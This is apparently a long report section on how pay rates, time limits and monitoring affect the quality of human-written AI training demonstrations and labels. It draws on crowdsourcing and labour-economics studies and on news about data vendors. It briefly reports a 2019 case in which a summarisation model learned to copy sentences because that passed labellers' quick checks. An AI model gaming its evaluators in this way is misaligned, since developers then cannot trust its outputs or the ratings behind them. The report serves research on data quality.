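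In the survey of Mechanical Turk workers in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0 per cent said that a bonus would make them put in more effort, and 49.3 per cent said the same of higher ordinary pay. Some added that a bonus only motivates them if the customer has a reputation for paying it. One worker in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* explained that people try to earn a decent hourly rate on each task, so they rush the ones that pay too little. These are self-reports, and workers have an interest in saying that higher pay improves quality. But piece rates do reward rushing, and Horton and Chilton found something similar in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), where some workers aimed for a particular sum of money instead of deciding whether each additional task was worth doing.

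The response to pay also varies from person to person. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports that Yin and Chen found in a later study that financial incentives improve the work of moderately engaged workers but hardly affect very engaged or very unengaged ones. Bernstein's Eager Beaver and Lazy Turker may both belong to the groups that hardly respond.

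### Who applies

Ho and colleagues took care to keep pay from affecting who took part. For the picture task, they first paid people 5 cents to agree to receive notices, then randomly assigned them to groups and showed each person only one offer. By contrast, a vendor that advertises a higher rate changes who does the work as well as how hard people work, and the change in who does the work may have the larger effect on demonstrations.

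Everyone has a reservation wage, the least they will accept for a job. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports that an offer of 25 cents for a long learning task recruited one person in 12 hours. A lawyer's reservation wage is far higher, and no bonus will get good legal answers out of people who never studied law. Similarly, a bonus couldn't help anyone hear the accented speech better, but a higher advertised rate might have attracted people who grew up with the accent.

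The evidence that higher pay attracts better people is weak. Andersen and Lau found no significant differences in age, sex, ethnicity or politics between people who signed up at $2 and those who signed up at $8, but they couldn't measure experience. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of work on rating search results, reports that Kazai and colleagues found more qualified workers at higher pay and more sloppy ones at lower pay. Higher pay sometimes also attracted unethical workers, so the review recommends combining it with strong quality control.

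High rates can also make workers rush. A worker in the 2023 survey said that when pay is extremely high, people hurry to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. The market for expert work in 2026 is much like this, with hundreds of people competing for each new batch. A high rate attracts more applicants, good and bad, so it improves the pool of writers only if the vendor can tell them apart, for example with a screening test like OpenAI's.

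Pay also affects whether workers stay. *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* describes a study that asked workers to come back for further sessions. Higher pay made them more satisfied and less likely to drop out, but their work was no better. The paper's explanation is that people on Mechanical Turk do a decent job even for low pay because they fear having their work rejected. Keeping workers also benefits a vendor in ways that a single session doesn't show. Locu's best reviewers came from workers who had stayed long enough for the company to know them.

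### Whether writing a demonstration responds to effort

None of these experiments varied the pay for writing demonstrations, so a judgment has to rest on how the task compares with those that researchers did test. Much of writing demonstrations resembles proofreading. A writer who reads the lease will do better than one who doesn't, and reading it twice makes them more likely to notice clause 14. Checking a calculation, following up a source and rereading the instructions also take time and remove errors.

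Other parts resemble the transcription tasks. Almost any writer will correctly name the capital of Norway for any pay, as with the handwriting. If the prompt asks for the mechanism of an unfamiliar chemical reaction, a writer without the training will get it wrong no matter how much they are paid, as with the accented speech. So more effort probably improves a demonstration when the writer knows the subject and the answer takes work to get right. Developers now pay experts for roughly this kind of prompt.

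A vendor could run the pilot test that Ho and colleagues recommend, but would have to adapt it. Some prompts take longer than others, so the vendor should compare writers on the same prompt. Time is also an unreliable measure of effort, because the slowest writer may be the one who knows least, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer will finish quickly and may still get a high score. Defects in an answer are harder to count than planted typos, so graders would have to read the source document, such as a lease, themselves.

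Randomising pay would give clearer evidence. The vendor would hire all the writers at one rate, then offer a randomly chosen half a bonus. Graders would score the answers without knowing who had been offered it. If 30 per cent of answers written without the bonus are defective, about 300 answers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent, provided each answer came from a different writer. At 15 minutes an answer and $50 an hour, the 600 answers would cost about $7,500 before bonuses and grading.

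## Piece rates, hourly pay and the neglect of what is not measured

A vendor can count the answers a writer submits and the answers its reviewers accept, but it can't easily tell whether the writer read a lease before answering a question about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when an employer pays for the part of a job it can count, workers shift their limited attention to that part and give less to the rest. They shift more of it when the reward is stronger.

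Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in writing and speaking. Both could be right, since a teacher who responds strongly to money will both work harder and shift more attention to the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes test answers to improve her own performance rating.

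### The multitask argument

In the simplest version of the model, a worker spends effort t₁ on output and t₂ on care, and how tired the worker gets depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The employer has a measure of output, perhaps an imprecise one, but no measure of care. It pays

wage = β + α × measured output

where β is a fixed amount and α is the piece rate. Effort moved from care to output earns money and is no more tiring. So if α is above zero, even slightly, a worker who thinks only of pay and tiredness puts no effort into care at all.

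If α is zero, pay gives the worker no reason to favour output over care, or care over output. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without extra reward. Within that amount, a worker on a fixed wage doesn't mind how their effort is divided, and will divide it as the employer asks. If output is worthless without care, the employer therefore gets nothing of value from a piece rate, but gets some of both from a fixed wage. The best contract of this form has no piece rate, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income.

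Few writers are so single-minded. The milder, general result is that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the reward should be for other parts that compete with it for attention. When parts of a job help each other instead, the piece rate should be higher under the model. A writer who has read a lease once can answer a second question about it faster and better, so a vendor that groups questions by document could pay per answer with less harm.

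Holmstrom and Milgrom use the argument to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, while contracts for remodelling a home seldom do, though delays are miserable for the people living there. Unlike a commercial buyer, a homeowner mostly can't specify and inspect the quality of the work, so a bonus for speed would take the builder's attention away from details that only show later.

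They also suggest why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their model, contractors keep the long-term value of what they build up, which gives them a reason to look after it. For a journalist, this could be a reputation, because the journalist's name is on the article. People who write demonstrations are also contractors, but their work doesn't carry their names. They may want to protect their score with the vendor, but that score depends on the same reviewers who accept their answers.

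### What hurrying pays

Suppose a vendor pays $12 for each accepted answer about a lease. Careful answers take 40 minutes each, and reviewers accept 98 per cent of them. Hurried answers take 15 minutes each, and reviewers accept 85 per cent.

| | Answers per hour | Accepted per hour | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.5 | 1.47 | $17.64 |
| Hurried | 4 | 3.40 | $40.80 |

The careful writer has a nearly perfect record and earns less than half as much. For care to pay better, reviewers would have to reject more than about 63 per cent of hurried answers:

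1 − 0.98 × (15 ÷ 40) = 0.63

The $12 rate doesn't appear in this formula. If the vendor doubles it, the careful writer earns $35.28 an hour and the hurried one $81.60, and the reviewers still need to reject 63 per cent. In the earlier example of a $50 answer, doubling the pay got the writer to read the lease because the extra effort had a fixed cost of $15. Here, a careful writer gives up the pay for other answers they could have finished in the same time, and that loss rises with the rate.

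The $50 example applies to a writer with one task left in the queue, and the $12 example to a writer with plenty. Even the writer with one task left earns little more by taking care at these prices, because 25 minutes of extra work raises the expected payment by $1.56, or less than $4 an hour.

Reducing the time a careful answer takes does more to encourage care than raising the rate. If a better search tool let the writer find every relevant clause and finish a careful answer in 20 minutes, reviewers would need to reject only about 27 per cent of hurried answers. Nakano and colleagues' survey question about which tools would help contractors keep to a high standard therefore also bears on incentives.

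The vendor could instead pay $17.64 an hour. A careful accepted answer would still cost it $12, but the writer would earn nothing extra by hurrying or by taking care. Taking care could still help the writer keep the job, which the comparison ignores under both schemes. Under the piece rate, a writer caught skipping the lease might lose the account as well as the $12.

### Piece rates in the field

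The best-known evidence for piece rates comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates, guaranteeing them roughly their old wage if they earned less under the new system. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 per cent and that profits also rose. His working paper of the same title (1996) had put the gain in output at 20 to 36 per cent, depending on what he held constant. In that version, more than half of the gain came from the average installer doing more, and the rest from keeping and attracting the most productive installers.

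This doesn't contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom, because installers lost money when they did bad work. According to the website Living Economics, they had to fix their faulty jobs at their own expense, so an installer who rushed and made a mistake spent part of the day working unpaid. If a badly fitted windscreen leaks, the customer complains and the company can look up who fitted it. But no tenant relies on a demonstration about a lease, so nobody complains that it left out clause 14.

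Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, measured speed and errors. They set up what looked like an ordinary internship at an IT company in Shenzhen and hired 60 students to enter answers from survey questionnaires. Another project had already entered and checked the same questionnaires, so a computer could find nearly every mistake. The students started on a time rate, under which a manager warned them about errors but didn't fine them. Halfway through, everyone moved to a piece rate with a fine for mistakes. The researchers had randomly assigned each student a 50 per cent or 10 per cent chance of having their work checked each day.

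The piece rate made people type more. When their work was checked closely, they also made fewer mistakes, but their output rose less. Both groups switched pay schemes at the same point, so some of the extra speed may have come from practice, but practice can't explain the difference between the groups. Students who found the work meaningful typed more and made fewer errors than others. Those who had expected to earn more than the job paid also typed more, but less accurately.

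Heywood and colleagues conclude that employers needn't fear piece rates if they watch quality closely enough. They cite an experiment by Shi (2010) on workers who thinned trees, in which a piece rate raised output without lowering quality. The workers had to redo sampled trees that failed the standard, much as Safelite's installers had to redo windscreens. They also cite Freeman and Kleiner (2005) on a shoe manufacturer whose productivity fell but whose quality and profits improved after it gave up piece rates.

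Where workers don't expect anyone to measure quality, the evidence is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories extra pay for quantity and hired inspectors to measure quality without the workers' knowledge. The workers produced more and quality fell, but the drop was statistically significant only among those whose basic pay was a flat rate. Workers whose basic pay was already a piece rate may have been taking so little care that quality could not fall much further. The published result is more cautious than an earlier version of the paper, which reports on 126 workers and calls the evidence for the trade-off "sharp".

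Writing demonstrations is more like the work in the factory with hidden inspectors than the work in the data-entry office. Heywood and colleagues could compare each questionnaire with a clean copy, but a developer has no clean copies of the answers it is buying. A vendor can pay a piece rate for typing because finding a typing error costs almost nothing. Finding a shortcut in an answer about a lease costs more because a reviewer has to read the lease.

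### Looking for planets by the minute

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared forms of pay on a task with more room for judgment. Volunteers on a site called Planet Hunters look through graphs of the brightness of distant stars. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, and the volunteers draw a box around the dip in the graph. Mao and colleagues gave the same task to workers on Mechanical Turk, whose pay did not depend on accuracy. Astronomers had inserted artificial dips into some of the graphs, so the researchers knew the right answers for those.

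The researchers randomly assigned workers to be paid per graph, per box drawn or per minute. In a pilot, they set the rates so that each would come to $4.80 an hour if workers behaved like the volunteers. But workers paid per box drew 1.96 boxes on each graph, compared with the volunteers' 1.25, and earned almost $11 an hour. Some made more than $30 an hour.

Mao and colleagues then lowered the rates for graphs and boxes to bring earnings closer together, and ran the experiment again with 356 new workers.

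| Pay | Earned per hour | Seconds per graph | Boxes per graph | Boxes that were right | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per box | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Volunteers | nothing | about 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per graph went fastest and missed the most dips. On the hardest graphs, they found far fewer dips than the volunteers or the workers paid per box. Workers paid by the minute spent over 60 per cent longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and were more accurate on both measures. The volunteers' times may include answering extra questions the site asked them.

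These differences arose even though few of the workers seem to have been trying to cheat. In the exit survey, fear of having submitted poor work was among the most common reasons for stopping. Some worried that a rejection would damage their record, and others wanted to do the job properly. Mao and colleagues suggest that a worker paid per box might honestly see more dips in a noisy graph. Similarly, a writer paid per answer might sincerely feel that an answer is finished after 15 minutes.

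At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40 per cent more than under the per-graph rate. The share of dips found rose by 4.3 percentage points and the share of correct boxes by 5.3. Whether this improvement is worth the extra money depends on how much a missed dip matters, just as the value of a careful demonstration depends on how much an error harms the model.

The example of pay per box is also a reason not to pay for a visible feature of an answer. A vendor that paid by the word would get longer answers, and one that paid for each criterion in a rubric would get more criteria, some of them useless. Counting words or criteria measures the writing more directly than counting finished tasks, but a writer can still produce more of either without taking more care. The way output is paid for also matters, since Mason and Watts got better work from a quota than from a piece rate.

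### OpenAI's labellers, 2019 to 2021

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had freelancers working through Scale AI choose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. They trained a model on these choices, and it became what they called a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the original 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. The labellers liked this, and for Reddit posts they preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time.

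Ziegler and colleagues point out that labellers can very easily see whether a summary copies the original, so those who mainly check for copying can work quickly. The project collected labellers' choices while the model was training, which made quality control harder, and nobody noticed this habit in time. Scale had also changed its usual quality systems to return answers very fast.

Copying also had an advantage in accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model, and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, so those who favoured copied sentences were partly following their instructions.

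Ziegler and colleagues describe Scale's quality checks but not how it paid the freelancers, so it is unclear whether a piece rate was to blame. A labeller on an hourly wage might also find a quick check attractive. The episode does show that a shortcut can pass from the people who supply the data into the model. The labellers could check for copying without weighing up the whole summary, and the model learned to produce summaries that passed that check.

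By 2020 OpenAI was paying its summary labellers by the hour. Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers paid training, sometimes telling them straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, to expose ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. This step took time and produced no extra comparisons, so a worker on a piece rate would have had good reason to skimp on it. Speed still mattered because slow labellers could lose their place on the project.

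The better summaries that followed can't be attributed to hourly pay, because OpenAI had also moved to large batches, used much bigger models, and started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. That starting point alone could have reduced the copying. When Ziegler and colleagues used such a starting point in 2019, with choices collected in the old way, the rate of whole-sentence copying was only 6 per cent for Reddit posts and 30 per cent for news.

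Both of these projects collected comparisons. In 2021, WebGPT also collected about 6,200 written demonstrations. They took an average of 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total, and Nakano and colleagues paid contractors by the hour. A large majority of the contractors who answered the survey thought the pay was fair and enjoyed the work, although a significant minority found it repetitive. The survey covered only contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it missed those who had left early.

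Contractors were asked to write "N/A" in the survey if they had no shortcuts to report. Nakano and colleagues say that this answer was rare across questions of this kind, so many contractors had probably found faster ways of working even though speed earned them nothing. Some of these may have been harmless, such as a better way to search. WebGPT had no writers on a piece rate, so it can't show how many more shortcuts such writers would have taken.

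### The case against hourly pay

Employers' first worry about hourly pay is that people will do less than they could. In Lazear's account, a company that pays by the hour sets a minimum output and fires people who keep falling below it. Anyone who could do more has no reason to, since the wage is the same, and the most able people look for jobs that pay more for their ability. According to Living Economics, Safelite's installers had settled into an unspoken limit on how much each of them did while they were paid by the hour.

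Employers have more trouble telling when someone working at home spends part of a billed hour on something else, such as making lunch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that more of a home worker's pay should depend on performance, because a fixed wage relies on the employer being able to limit what else the worker does. Vendors of demonstrations employ people at home, which favours a piece rate, but the quality of the work is hard to measure, which favours an hourly wage. The theory doesn't settle which matters more.

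In Mao and colleagues' experiment, workers paid by the minute were inactive for 14.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for those paid per graph. Even without the idle time, they spent about 29 seconds on each graph against 19, so most of the extra time probably went into the work. If lease writers on $17.64 an hour idled for 15 per cent of their paid time, a careful answer would take 47 paid minutes instead of 40, and each accepted answer would cost the vendor about $14 instead of $12. The extra $2 is modest if the alternative is answers written by people who never opened the lease.

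However, the estimate comes from small jobs in which Mao and colleagues warned workers after two minutes of inactivity and ended the session after three. Writers without such controls might pad their time more, and those who expect to be on a project for weeks have more to gain by stretching it out.

Vendors guard against padding with software like the time tracker Mercor requires. This software intrudes on people's homes and can discourage the work the vendor wants. Mao and colleagues counted anyone who did nothing for 30 seconds as inactive, which is reasonable when the task is to draw boxes, but a writer reading clause 14 of a lease may go much longer without touching the keyboard. If the software registers only typing and clicks, and the vendor cuts pay for minutes without either, the writer will learn to type more and read less, and care will suffer as it does when pay depends on output.

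Close supervision may also put people off. Heywood and colleagues found that strict checking seemed to demotivate the students under a time rate but improved their accuracy under a piece rate with fines. They recommend combining time rates with careful selection of workers rather than close supervision. The students who found the work meaningful did well, and OpenAI's paid trials and training periods were a way to find such people before trusting them with an hourly wage.

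A vendor can also set a minimum speed, as OpenAI did for its labellers. If the minimum is well below a careful writer's usual pace, it removes the worst idlers without hurrying anyone else. If it is close to that pace, writers who read long documents fall below it first, which gives them the same reason to skip pages as writers paid per answer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured parts of the work to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A vendor could pay one person for each date, sum and notice period correctly extracted from the lease, and pay another by the hour to write the answer. Anyone can check an extracted date in seconds, but a missing clause is as hard to notice in a list of extracts as in a finished answer, so the second person would still need time to read the lease.

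## Time limits, throughput targets and shortcuts in writing

An hourly wage gives a writer no reason to skip pages of a lease until the paid time runs out. Suppose a vendor pays $40 an hour but won't pay for more than 30 minutes on any one answer. An answer that takes 50 minutes then earns $20, or $24 an hour. In general, a writer who spends t minutes on an answer, at w dollars an hour and with a limit of L minutes, gets

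pay = w × (the smaller of t and L) ÷ 60

A stricter vendor could refuse to pay anything for a late answer.

| Minutes spent | Payment when paid time stops at 30 minutes | Earnings per hour | Payment when late answers earn nothing | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $13.33 | $40 | $13.33 | $40 |
| 30 | $20 | $40 | $20 | $40 |
| 50 | $20 | $24 | $0 | $0 |
| 75 | $20 | $16 | $0 | $0 |

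For the first 30 minutes, the writer earns an ordinary hourly wage. After that, the pay is a piece rate of $20, so every extra minute lowers their hourly earnings. Under the stricter rule, a writer who still has a clause to read at minute 28 risks losing the whole $20 by reading it.

When writers gain nothing by finishing early, a time limit does no harm on easy prompts, but it rushes them on the prompts that take longest. Even if answers take 25 minutes on average, a 30-minute limit is too short for a writer who needs 50 minutes to answer a question about a four-page lease.

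A throughput target is more flexible than a time limit on each answer because writers can make up for slow answers with quick ones. Suppose a writer has one lease question that takes 50 minutes and three other questions that take 20 minutes each, 110 minutes in all. A target of two answers an hour allows 120 minutes, so the writer meets it. With a 30-minute limit on each answer, the vendor would pay for only 90 of the 110 minutes. But if writers can choose their tasks, a target also encourages them to leave the long leases for someone else.

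### Experiments with less time

Less time can improve some kinds of work. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked workers on the site CrowdFlower to judge whether documents were relevant to a search query. They checked judgments made under several kinds of time limit, and with no limit, against editors' judgments of the same documents. Time limits improved the judgments overall and made them cheaper to collect. Judgments were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

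Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, argue that time limits can be fairer to workers too. Customers usually set a flat payment by estimating how long a task takes, and these estimates can be very wrong. They cite one customer that paid 168 per cent more than it would have for the time people actually spent, and another case in which workers got 16 per cent less than the intended minimum wage. If everyone has the same time, a flat payment comes closer to giving them the same hourly wage.

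Lim and colleagues tested how a time limit affects people's work. They recruited 30 people on the research site Prolific, taught them to tell ten dog breeds apart, and randomly assigned them to three equal groups. Everyone saw 250 photographs, each shown for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds depending on the group, and could then take as long as they liked to name the breed.

| Viewing time | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the dog was small in the picture |
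|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

The average accuracy figures treat two often-confused terrier breeds as one. The group with the most time did slightly worse than the one-second group, perhaps because they got bored waiting for the picture to vanish before they could answer. Four of the ten complained about the wait. With so few people in each group, the difference may also be chance.

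All 30 people had a time limit. For comparison, Lim and colleagues used an older set of labels by 2,571 people who had no limit, but those people worked on another site and sorted low-resolution pictures into broad categories such as frogs and airplanes. The one-second group was about as accurate as this older group, but that doesn't show how accurate its ten members would have been with more time.

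The older labels show why extra time may do little to improve judgments. Nearly everyone who labeled that set spent longer on the pictures they got wrong than on the ones they got right. They were probably slow because those pictures were hard, and the extra time didn't lead them to the right answer.

### Why composing is different

Someone judging a document or a photograph chooses from a short list of answers, and a glance is often enough. Writing an answer about a lease involves reading the lease, finding the clauses that matter, working out how they fit together, drafting the answer and checking it. A writer who runs short of time has to skip one of these steps. The draft is the only step the vendor is certain to see, so the writer is most likely to skip the reading or the checking.

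Customers can also combine quick judgments. Lim and colleagues repeatedly drew three people from a group and kept a label only if at least two of them agreed on it. These labels were more than 99 per cent accurate even with a tenth of a second's viewing. This produced labels for an average of 161 of the 250 pictures in the fastest group and 212 in the one-second group. A customer could therefore use a short limit for most pictures and show the rest again for longer. A vendor can't combine three written answers about a lease in this way, and three writers who all stopped reading before clause 14 would agree on a wrong answer.

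The two experiments also used a different kind of time limit. Lim and colleagues restricted how long people could look, and paid them no matter how long they took to answer. They warn customers against letting a task time out without payment, and warn that a limit of several minutes on a long document would tie the worker to one task until it was done, whereas a one-second limit lets people pause between pictures.

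Lim and colleagues cite a study by Walczyk and colleagues in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. Powers and Fowles (1996), in *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, had prospective graduate students write one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays got higher marks on average, and self-described slow writers gained no more from the extra time than self-described fast ones.

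Writing an essay is closer to writing a demonstration than naming dogs is, and this result favours the conditions view. But the students wrote from general knowledge, so they had no lease to skip, and they were writing for a mark instead of for pay. Together, the experiments suggest that a time limit does little harm, and may help, while it only removes idle time, but that it starts to reduce quality once it cuts into the work. The 40-minute limit on the essays had reached that point. A vendor that doesn't know how long a careful answer takes can't tell whether a new limit will only remove idle time or cut into the work.

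### Shrinking limits in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed for his 2026 article reported that as projects went on, they had to do more in less time for less pay. Katya's third project at Mercor was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to write a prompt that the model would fail on. She had the same amount of time for this harder task and earned $8 an hour less.

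The television producer whom Dzieza's article calls Chris saw colleagues post on Slack that they had gone over the time target on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right. By the next day they were gone from the project. Chris feared the same would happen to him, so he turned off the time tracker while he read instructions. When he passed the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid.

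Working off the clock keeps up the quality of the answers for a while, at the writer's expense. It also misleads the vendor. If an answer takes 50 minutes and the writer records 30, the limit looks achievable, and the vendor has an apparent reason to shorten it again. Writers who report their time honestly then look slow by comparison.

In October 2026, Bianet reported that a contractor's client, not the company that had hired her, cut the time for each task. The project's workforce tripled in the same period. The contractor, whom Bianet interviewed, guessed that the client wanted to make sure no task ever sat idle.

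In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing similar work. He had retired from a government job where he told staff to check their work two or three times, and he took on AI training out of curiosity. His tasks had timers. The system calculated his performance from the time he took and gave the task to someone else if he ran over. He says he works quickly on a computer and still had to rush. He calls a fixed time for work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive". He doesn't name the company. Most of his tasks were matching images and reviewing a model's output, with a little prompt writing.

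*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, a blog post, quotes a September 2025 Guardian report in which a woman who rated answers for Google at the contractor GlobalLogic said her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes roughly two minutes, so if a task had one such response, the cut reduced the time for everything else from about 28 minutes to 13. Google told the Guardian that raters work for its suppliers, and that their ratings are one of many combined measures and don't directly affect its models. GlobalLogic declined to comment. She was rating answers, but a writer who has to check facts would lose time in the same way.

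Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That expectation may well explain the distress over cancelled projects, but not why the same task should take less time in its second month. One innocent explanation is that people get faster with practice. But vendors also press workers to speed up when a task takes more work than its price covers.

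Dzieza counted three class actions against Mercor in six months, all claiming that it treats people as independent contractors while exerting "extraordinary control" over them. Surge AI faces similar claims. According to Bianet, Scale AI denied but settled claims that included unpaid time in queues and invasive screen monitoring. The settlement doesn't establish whether those claims were true. As Dzieza and Bianet describe them, these suits concern what companies owe their workers, not whether short time limits made the data worse.

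Workers on different projects report changes in the same direction. But unhappy workers are more likely to talk to a reporter, and each worker sees too little of a project to say whether its answers got worse. The vendors could find out by comparing review scores before and after each cut, but they have not published such a comparison.

### Stock phrasings and pasted translations

Most of what researchers know about shortcuts in writing comes from datasets built for other purposes. One is a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To create it, workers on Mechanical Turk read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

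Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program to guess which of three kinds of sentence a worker had written, without showing it the caption. If the workers had written freely, the program should have been right about a third of the time. It was right 67 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent of the time on a second, more varied dataset.

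The program could do this because workers had fallen into habits. Given the caption "A woman is feeding a horse in a field", a worker can write a true sentence by making the caption vaguer ("A person is outdoors"), or one that might be true by adding a detail the caption doesn't mention ("A woman is feeding her favourite horse"). For a false sentence, the worker can write "A woman is sleeping", which also works for almost any other caption in which a woman is busy. Gururangan and colleagues found that words such as "sleeping" and "nobody" were strong signs of a false sentence.

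Each of these sentences is a correct answer to the task, so the fault is visible only when someone looks at thousands of them together. Demonstrations can have the same problem. Advising the tenant to consult a lawyer is a reasonable way to end one answer, but if a writer in a hurry ends every answer that way, the model will learn to do so too.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that such habits also vary between workers. In three datasets, a few people had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input identified each example's writer, and often did worse on examples by people whose work wasn't in the training data. The fastest writers supply the most demonstrations, so their habits have the most influence on the fine-tuned model.

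Stock phrasings may have causes other than hurry. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues looked at the instructions for 14 language datasets and found that workers often repeated patterns from the examples they had been given. A writer with plenty of time might do the same, believing that the customer wants this. In that case, more varied examples would help, but a longer time limit would not.

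Pasting in machine output is a less ambiguous shortcut. Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011), in *Crowdsourcing Translation*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to translate Urdu sentences into English. They displayed the Urdu as images to stop workers from pasting it into an online translator, but didn't measure how many would have cheated without this precaution. It worked because retyping the Urdu took effort. A chatbot can now read text from a screenshot, so the same precaution would delay today's writers by only a few seconds.

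### Pasted language-model text

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tried to measure how many crowd workers were using a chatbot to do their writing. They repeated a Mechanical Turk job from before ChatGPT existed, in which workers condensed abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers.

The researchers used two kinds of evidence. They trained a classifier to distinguish the summaries people had written for the earlier study from ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. They also recorded the workers' keystrokes, which showed whether someone had typed a summary or pasted it in. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because some people write in another program first or copy phrases from the abstract, but a summary that someone typed and revised word by word is unlikely to have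 come from a chatbot.

They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries (15 to 21 of them) were written with a language model, depending on the confidence threshold they set for the classifier. With such a small sample, chance alone widens the plausible range to roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Chatbots are also good at summarising, so the share may be lower for tasks they do badly.

In a later and larger study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to stop crowd workers from using chatbots. They estimated that about 30 per cent of workers used one to write a summary when given no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder to do so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half, to around one summary in seven.

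The summaries that workers wrote with a language model were good but resembled each other. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers not to use one, the summaries included fewer of the important keywords. A reviewer who scored each summary on its own might have preferred the ones written with a model. Similarly, a vendor that rewards high review scores may be rewarding the writers who cheat.

In a more recent survey, reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34 per cent of participants on an online research platform said they used language models to help answer open-ended questions. This is close to the earlier estimates but measures something else, since people who say yes may do it only occasionally, and others may not admit it.

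None of these people were writing demonstrations. There are only scattered reports of AI use in that work. Mercor had caught some contractors using AI, according to the Mint article, and employees of data companies told Dzieza that keeping out machine-written text is a constant battle. Neither source gave a number. The rate among experts could be lower, because they earn more and have more to lose, or higher, because each task takes hours and a chatbot saves them more time.

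Developers who deliberately train on model-written answers can choose the model, check the results and pay very little. If a writer pastes in a model's answer as a demonstration, the developer pays an expert's rate for the work of a model it didn't choose. The developer usually hired the expert because models get the question wrong, so the pasted answer is likely to contain the mistake the developer was trying to correct.

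### Does time pressure cause the shortcuts?

In Dzieza's article, a retail expert attributes a shortcut she took to a shorter time limit. Her task was to write requests for inventory dashboards that a model would fail to produce. After managers cut her target from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off the monitoring software, gave her prompt to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

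The order of events fits the conditions view, and she had no obvious reason to invent a story in which she broke the rules. But she is only one person, and she was writing a prompt rather than an answer. Models have also become harder to stump as they improve. A linguist on another project went from finishing three or four tasks a week to barely one. Even someone with eight hours might turn to a chatbot if the task had become nearly impossible.

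| Work | Did anyone vary time or pay? | What people produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddalena and colleagues | Time | Judgments of relevance | Better with a limit |
| Lim and colleagues | Time, without an untimed group | Names of dog breeds | Much worse only at 0.1 seconds |
| Powers and Fowles | Time | Essays | Better marks with 60 minutes than with 40 |
| Gururangan and colleagues | Neither | Short sentences | Stock phrasings were common |
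| Geva and colleagues | Neither | Questions and sentences | Habits differed between workers |
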